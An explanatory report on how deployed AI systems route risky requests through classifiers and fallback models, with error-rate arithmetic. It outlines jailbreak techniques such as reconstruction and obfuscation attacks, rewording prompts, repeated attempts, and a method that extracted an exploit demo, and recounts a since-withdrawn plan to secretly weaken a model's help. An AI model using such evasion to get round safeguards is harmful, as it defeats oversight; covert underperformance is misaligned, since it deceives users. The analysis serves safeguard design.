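# Reliability of per-request risk routing in a deployed AI agent

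## What per-request risk routing is

Risk routing means handling dangerous requests to an AI system differently from harmless ones. A component called the router assigns each request to a risk class, a category of possible harm such as offensive cybersecurity or biology. The class determines which model answers, what limits apply to that model, or how closely the developer watches. Because the router classifies every request, requests in the same conversation can be handled differently. Two American companies already use risk routing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests to a weaker model, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has passed some emotionally sensitive messages to a more careful one.

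Per-request risk routing appeals to developers because it lets them release a very capable model to the general public while holding back a small part of what the model can do. Safety then depends on judging each request correctly. The main alternative, architectural separation, avoids this dependence by keeping dangerous capabilities in different models, accounts or permissions.

### Agents, requests, model calls and sessions

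An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools, files and memory to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes much the same distinction and does not count simple chatbots as agents.

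A request is one message or instruction that the system must answer, and answering it can take many calls to the model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives an example in which one request, to fix the failing tests in a file, takes four model calls. On the first call the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it opens the source file and the test file, on the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it reports that everything passes. A larger job can take dozens of tool uses. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot programming assistant, describes the same cycle and adds that every call includes the full history, including all earlier tool results.

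A session is all the requests and calls that share this history, which is not reset between steps. When the history outgrows the available space, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

It is not obvious what a router should look at, because the user's latest message is often a small part of what drives the model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that Anthropic's checks also cover memory, search results and files, so a document can set off a flag when nothing the user typed would. Some instructions do not come from a person. If Copilot stops in its unattended mode without marking the task complete, the software inserts a message in the user's place telling the model to continue. "Per request" can therefore mean per user message, per model call or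 per tool use, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which.

### What a router can sort by

The simplest way to route requests is by subject. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did not start with a finer rule because much of biology is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to prevent. Routing by subject avoids having to distinguish vaccine makers from weapon makers, but it also restricts harmless requests, such as those from students revising for an exam.

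A router can instead sort by uplift, which is what the model could add beyond what the person could get elsewhere. The class of a question then depends on which model receives it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers virology and toxicology questions that its more capable successor, Opus 5.5, passes back to it. The class also changes as the same help becomes available elsewhere. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards), Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw before then would have given an attacker a great deal of help, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

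Agent systems can also sort actions by their effects. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Claude Code's "auto mode" similarly requires no check for reading and searching files, or for editing files inside the project, since the user can review those edits afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most other actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, go to a classifier instructed to give more weight to an action's real-world impact than to its surface wording.

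These bases can lead to very different risk ratings for the same request. A supplier payment is risky by effect, though its subject is routine. A detailed question about a toxin is risky by subject, even though answering it changes no files and spends no money.

### What can follow

Once the router has assigned a class, the system can do any of the following.

- The main model answers normally. This can happen even after a flag: OpenAI runs a slower additional check on some requests to its GPT-5.6 models, and the response continues if it passes.
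- A less capable model answers, an arrangement known as fallback. Fable 5 hands over to one of Anthropic's Opus models in the same conversation, with a notice to the user.
- A more careful model answers. In OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this routing works message by message and that the switch is temporary.
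- No model answers. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning outright, with no fallback.
- A person decides. OpenAI recommends human oversight for cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. In Claude Code, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
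- The developer watches more closely. After a run of risky-looking requests, OpenAI may apply extra checks to everything an account sends for a while, whatever the subject. For agents that do security work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also tells customers to keep audit logs.

The options between answering and refusing exist largely because some requests are dual-use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no refusal suits dual-use requests badly, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. OpenAI trained the model itself to limit the detail. Fallback instead sends the request to a weaker model. A mistaken flag then matters less because the user still gets an answer, so the developer can flag requests more freely. But fallback only protects people if the weaker model isn't capable enough to help an attacker.

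### Routing for cost

Many AI products route requests for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic suggests sending easy, common questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model. The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this".

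Risk routing can use the same machinery as cost routing, and OpenAI built its distress routing on its cost router. But mistakes in risk routing are harder to detect. When a cost router picks wrongly, it gives a poor answer or wastes money, and the user often notices. OpenAI trained its router on signals of this kind, including users switching models by hand. When a risk router misses a harmful request, the user gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain. Some users also try to make a risk router fail, whereas users of a cost router mostly want it to work. The two routers often send requests in opposite directions too. For example, a cost router would send the hardest security question to the strongest model, while a risk router would keep it away from that model. Good results from cost routing are therefore weak evidence that risk routing works.

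### One conversation, three requests

Suppose a user working on a web application asks a coding agent to fix a bug that logs people out at random. Next she asks it to check the code for security flaws, and then to write a program that exploits one of the flaws it found.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four classes: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The bug fix is benign. Anthropic lists debugging among the activities its classifiers should leave alone, so the main model should answer. The boundary is still slightly unclear because the bug may turn out to be a security hole. Repairing a known hole also counts as benign, but attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from the repair.

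The search for flaws could fall into either dual-use class. Anthropic treats the work as low risk if other models or tools could find the same flaw, and as high risk otherwise. But the router has to classify the request before the search, when nobody knows what the agent will find. The same request from the same user might turn up a missing password check or a flaw that only a top expert would have spotted. A classifier that also reads the answer can correct for this, but only after the model has done the work. For Opus 5, Anthropic uses a cruder rule that is easier to apply in advance. The model is allowed to scan source code, but a request to scan compiled programs may fall back. Presumably a person who has the source code is more likely to have a right to search it for flaws.

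Even a correct classification does not guarantee an answer from the main model. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests.

The exploit is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 would refuse it or hand it to a weaker model. But penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, routinely write exploits. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request contains at best an unverified claim about these facts. Our user may want to prove to her manager that the flaw is real, but a thief with a stolen copy of the code would type the same words. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens exploit development to approved organisations, so a tester whom Anthropic has vetted can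 get a different answer.

The exploit request also affects which model handles later requests. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback while the flagged request remains in the history. If she next asks the agent to rename a variable, the weaker model may well handle that request too.

### Counting the errors

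A router that only flags or passes requests can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows all four, using invented numbers for a test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Router flags the request | Router lets it through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | True positive (90) | False negative (10) |
| Harmless request | False positive (5) | True negative (95) |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the router flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 95, or about 95%. It depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the router. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in this test, so the same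 router would have lower precision in use.

For a given classifier, a wider safety margin catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Auto mode handles the trade-off in two stages. A quick filter errs toward blocking, and a slower review then checks whatever the filter caught. The review clears many harmless actions, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also lets some dangerous ones through.

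A request's row in the table depends on who decides what counts as harmful. When Fable 5 diverts a professional virologist's question, the router has followed its policy, which covers dual-use research. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of the policy, so it would not count this diversion as one, but the virologist, whose work is harmless, would. Two honest reports on the same router could differ considerably just because they define a false positive differently.

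They could also differ because they tested it under different conditions, of which three matter most here. The first is ordinary traffic, where nearly every request is harmless and the main worry is how often the router gets in the way. The second is users who try to deceive the router. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology as routine research. Such a person can keep rewording a request until something gets through, so an average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well the router would resist them. The third is conversations that change. The user with the logout bug went from a harmless repair to an exploit in only three messages, and she may not have planned it. A router for an agent has to detect that shift while most of the conversation history is still about debugging.

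## How deployed routers classify a request

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sorts requests with two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every request. The second uses more compute and checks only the requests that the first one flags. The design came from Anthropic's earlier work to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The papers from that work give far more detail than Anthropic has given about Fable 5.

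### The pipeline in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how it handles cybersecurity requests:

1. An activation probe screens all traffic. This is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal computations rather than its text.
2. Anything the probe flags goes to a safety classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block.
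4. On most interfaces, an Opus model then answers the blocked request.

The linear probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

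A flag from the probe only triggers a check by a second-stage classifier, so Anthropic can let the probe flag often. When Anthropic tried such a system on traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations ended in a block. The final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the classifier could override the probe's flag despite having slightly less weight. The classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so the system's recall can't be higher than the probe's.

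The classifiers check the user's words, files, search results and material from connected services such as email. They keep checking while the model writes, so they can block an answer before it starts or partway through. In an agent's task, a block can come after many turns. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early turns presumably looked like ordinary programming.

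At launch, every fallback request went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends those about biology and chemistry to the newer Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The split makes sense because Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity fallback to Opus 4.8, so an exploit request sent to Opus 5 might be diverted again.

The main model can also refuse a request because of its own safety training. Anthropic's billing guide distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, although a developer's program receives the same "refusal" signal for both.

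### What users and developers see

Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and label the answer with the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Developers who call the model from their own software get no fallback model unless they ask for one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a refusal, usually with a category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or other harms. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or name up to three themselves. If the fallback model is overloaded, the request stays refused. If a streamed answer is blocked partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written.

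After a fallback, routing in that conversation stops being per request for about an hour. Anthropic's servers store which model took over and send later requests straight to the weaker model without running Fable 5, provided the developer still has fallback enabled. Anthropic does this to avoid attempts that would "predictably be declined again".

When an agent divides a task among sub-agents, the task can run on two models at once. According to Anthropic's developer guide, as quoted by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), when a sub-agent triggers a refusal, only that sub-agent falls back to another model, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. A developer then has to check the record of each call to find out which model handled it.

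Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective at building frontier language models, without telling the user, whenever it detected such work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reproduces the original text, which includes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected, including safety experts who usually side with the company. Within days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with an ordinary visible fallback, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Visibility affects reliability as well as trust, because users who don't know about a diversion can't report a mistaken one, and Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its classifiers.

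### Training a classifier from a written constitution

The method behind these classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). It starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and what to block. The paper's example for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier blocks too much harmless chemistry.

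Language models then use the rules to generate training examples. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train two classifiers on the combined data, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

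At each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the prediction crosses a threshold. Early in training, the researchers scored each token's prediction separately, which made learning stable. They then shifted gradually to scoring the highest prediction so far. This matches real use, where a single crossing ends the answer.

This method lets developers change the policy by editing the rules and retraining. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. The method's weakness is that the training examples are synthetic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

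### How well the first version worked

Anthropic tested the first version by paying outsiders to attack it (red-teaming). It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that works across a class of harmful tasks. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

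None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report had acceptable answers to more than five. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording harmful questions to sound innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points through length.

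This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. Refusing that much traffic should also make a classifier hard to get past.

The paper's better-known figures come from a second system, with smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of human red-teamers. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Running the model took 23.7% more compute.

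The researchers also applied the improved training method to the broader constitution that the human red-teamers had attacked. That system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, over four times the increase for the chemical-weapons version. The human red-teaming results and the low refusal rate come from different systems, so the paper doesn't show that one system had both strengths. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

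### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues first attacked the old design and found two weaknesses. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request across something harmless, such as a codebase, and asks the model to reassemble them. In obfuscation attacks, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Both work because the old system judged the input and the output separately, and each looked harmless on its own.

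These attacks also make the answers the attacker gets less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Their first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the cheaper classifier with the probe.

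Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole conversation, although the harmful part might begin only near the end. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to give the harmless opening a high score too. To avoid this, the researchers first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. They then weighted each position in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Low-scoring positions get almost no weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. High scores in a harmless conversation get a heavy penalty.

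On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the best probe almost matched a classifier built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

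| System | Computing cost of the safeguards, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in series | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
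| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could be partly luck. These numbers don't distinguish the last two systems. No participant found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

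Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the old design as rebuilt for the new paper, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without acting on the results. That figure counts every flag, correct or not, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate. But nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can hardly have been much higher.

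These rates don't apply to Fable 5, because the two papers tested classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions, while Fable 5 restricts much of cybersecurity and biology. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the papers' rates, since a session can hold many requests, but Fable 5's broader restrictions surely account for much of the difference.

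The training also differed. For cybersecurity, Anthropic started with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. The 2025 paper had tested only a chatbot with preset questions and left robustness in other settings as an open question.

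### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic gives examples for each of the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers distinguish.

| Category | What the activities have in common | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | They help attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all |
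| High-risk dual use | They could do great harm but belong to security professionals' daily work | Writing exploits, penetration testing, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | They lean towards defence | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
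| Benign use | They offer little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, log analysis, managing patches, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Some neighbouring activities fall at opposite ends of this scale. Reverse-engineering malware is benign, while debugging malware is prohibited. A person who pastes in a malicious program and asks why one of its functions fails could be doing either. Phishing that delivers malware is also prohibited, but these classifiers don't cover scams without malware, which other classifiers may catch.

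The router has to reduce the four categories to one decision, whether to block the request, and the safety margin determines the threshold for blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and that the margin is much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic accepted more false positives so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

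The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier probably unlocks only harmless responses. According to Anthropic, one such attack was a method that Amazon researchers found in June 2026. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls in response to the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks.

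Before restoring access, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore widened what it flags in response to an attack that, in its view, had exposed nothing dangerous. A developer under this kind of pressure has a strong reason to err towards blocking, and much of the resulting disruption falls on ordinary programmers.

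### Routers built on other principles

OpenAI's biology filter also has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the content relates to biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute runs. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly. Topic is usually easier to recognise than intent, so a topic filter should make fewer mistakes on plainly worded requests. However, it also has to send harmless biology requests, such as students' homework, to the second classifier, and an attacker may be able to evade it by disguising a biology question as another topic.

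For cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on the slower second check described earlier and looks more closely at accounts that send a series of risky-looking requests. Judging the account as well as the request can catch a pattern that no single request reveals.

OpenAI's September 2025 safety router moves individual sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a more careful model. A careless or overly agreeable reply could harm a user in distress, so a model that reasons for longer may be safer. Fable 5's fallback instead reduces capability, because a strong model could teach an attacker something dangerous.

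Many subscribers reacted angrily. Some had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth they valued, and found that another model was answering some of their messages. They objected to losing a choice they had paid for and to not being clearly told when a switch happened. Turley replied that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. Fable 5's users don't have to ask, because Anthropic labels the answer.

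Organisations that run their own models can build a router from open-source parts. One example is vLLM Semantic Router, from the community around vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Before a request reaches a model, the router runs small text classifiers on it to identify its subject and look for personal data or jailbreak attempts. The operator writes rules that determine which model answers and whether it should reason at length. The router is designed largely to save money. The operator has to decide which subjects count as dangerous and which model is weak enough to receive them.

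## What small error rates add up to

Some of a router's behaviour can be calculated before anyone tests it. An error rate that looks negligible for one request can produce thousands of mistakes in a day's traffic, or make an attacker who keeps trying likely to succeed. Developers rarely publish the numbers needed for these calculations, especially the share of requests that are harmful, so the figures in the examples are invented except where a source is given.

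### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a router with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate handles 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct.

This surprises people because they overlook the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful (here 1 in 10,000). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

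Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 records, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-positive rate, detecting only 70% of the records lowers the share of real alarms to 58%. When harm is this rare, that share depends mostly on the false-positive rate and very little on the detection rate.

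The general relationship is:

precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × recall / false-positive rate

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the router is to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. The example router's ratio is 95, but it would have to be 9,999 for half the flags to be correct at this base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that predict violent crime. It estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for one such tool, COMPAS, in a county where the base rate was 17.3%, so a little under half of its flags were correct. The example router's ratio is over twenty times that of COMPAS, yet 99% of the router's flags are wrong because harmful requests are much rarer.

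| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged, per million | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The example router is 99% accurate, but a router that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall instead, but warns that these also mislead if harmful examples are more common in the test than in real traffic. The router that had a precision of about 95% in the earlier balanced test would have a precision of only 0.18% in this traffic.

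The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Axelsson worried that a security officer who sees too many false alarms would learn to ignore them. That doesn't happen when flagged requests go straight to a fallback model, but the 9,999 users flagged by mistake get a weaker answer. If staff review flagged accounts, they may learn to ignore the flags too.

The classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic did much better than the example router, flagging 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. But if 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, a million requests would include only 100 harmful ones, so at most 100 of the 500 flags could have been correct.

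### Long agent tasks

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers check every user request. An agent may call the model many times for each request. If a router wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* harmless calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| False-positive rate per call | 50-call session with at least one false flag | 500-call task with at least one false flag |
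| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep interruptions below 1% of 500-call tasks, the router could wrongly flag only about one call in 50,000.

A single flag can also affect many later calls, because Fable 5 conversations stay with the weaker model after a fallback. If each false flag hands the rest of a 500-call task to the weaker model, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per call would result in that model handling about 21% of all calls.

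In practice the errors aren't independent, since calls in one session share a history. If a project contains a file that looks like malware, the router may flag call after call, while in most other projects it flags nothing. In the extreme case, the router flags every call in 0.1% of tasks and none in the rest. Only 0.1% of tasks are then affected instead of 39%, but the people working on them effectively can't use the strong model. The average rate per call is 0.1% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the errors are spread across many users or concentrated on a few.

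Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes both quick questions and long programming jobs. The rate for long jobs could be several times higher without changing the average much.

### Repeated attempts

The same formula applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the router and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the router could miss only about one attempt in 10,000.

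Repeated attempts are not independent in several ways, some of which help the defender. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending that text 100 times is no better than sending it once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on activation probes, describes random decision rules as undesirable because attackers can repeat a request until they get a favourable verdict. Even with a fixed rule, a classifier that reads the model's answer may reach different verdicts on identical requests, because the answer varies from run to run.

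The 1% may also be an average over attackers with very different chances of success. If one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have no chance, 1% of attackers succeed on the first attempt, and the share is still 1% after 100 attempts each.

On the other hand, attackers can learn from failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. Kramár and colleagues tested this with a language model that rewrote 100 harmful cybersecurity requests over up to ten turns, seeing each time whether its previous versions had worked. They compared the results with the formula for independent attempts, using the first turn's success rate, and found that repeating the first turn worked better than adapting. But this was one automated attacker, and a skilled human could well learn more from the same feedback, so the independent estimate isn't an upper limit.

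Failed attempts also leave traces. If the developer closed an account after five flagged requests, the attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the closure, though he could open another account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. The company aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

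The more harmful calls an attack needs, the more likely a classifier is to interrupt it. If its errors were independent, a classifier that recognised only one harmful call in ten would still interrupt 94% of attacks that needed 27 such calls. But it might interrupt them only after the agent had done much of the work.

### Two classifiers in series

When a system blocks a request only if two classifiers both flag it, their rates multiply. Suppose the first flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Of the requests the first flags, the second also flags 96% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The combined recall is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. In the traffic from the first example, this system still catches 95 harmful requests, but with about 500 false flags instead of 9,999, so precision rises from under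 1% to 16%.

The second classifier's error rates have to be measured on requests that the first has already flagged. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the right answer only if the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, and often they won't be. For example, almost any classifier will rate a penetration tester's request for a working exploit as suspicious. If the first classifier flags every harmless request that the second would flag, the combined false-positive rate is 1%, twenty times the figure from multiplication.

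Correlated misses do less harm in this design, because a request the first classifier misses stays missed whether or not the second would have caught it. Recall would be 95% if the two classifiers never missed the same request, and could be as high as 96% if their misses overlapped. Testing the classifiers separately therefore gives a fairly good estimate of recall but leaves the false-positive rate very uncertain. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a related gap in systems that pass a query through several models, where existing guarantees leave open how separate checks on each stage can control the risk of the whole procedure.

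Combining different kinds of classifier, such as the probe and language model that Cunningham and colleagues paired, should reduce the correlation between their errors. Multiplying the two error rates only approximates how that system performs, because the system blends the two scores. But Cunningham and colleagues measured their reported 0.05% on the whole system, so it needs no correction for correlated errors.

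### Where to set the threshold

So far the examples have taken the error rates as given, but a developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

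*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) gives the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

By the same rule, a router can have low precision and still be well set. The example router wrongly flags about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, but using it is still better than having no router if a miss does more than 105 times as much harm as a false flag. Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch on similar grounds. It expected many false positives but thought misuse could be catastrophic.

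Fallback lowers the threshold because it makes false positives less harmful. If a miss does 990 units of harm and refusing a harmless request does 10, the developer should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If fallback does only 1 unit of harm to a user with a harmless request, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. If, as Anthropic says, an answer from its fallback model is "a far better experience than an outright refusal", a safety margin is the natural result.

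This assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help. If it does half as much damage as the strong model would, diverting a harmful request saves only 495 units, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. If it does just as much damage, fallback has no benefit. Developers have to reconsider the threshold whenever they upgrade the fallback model.

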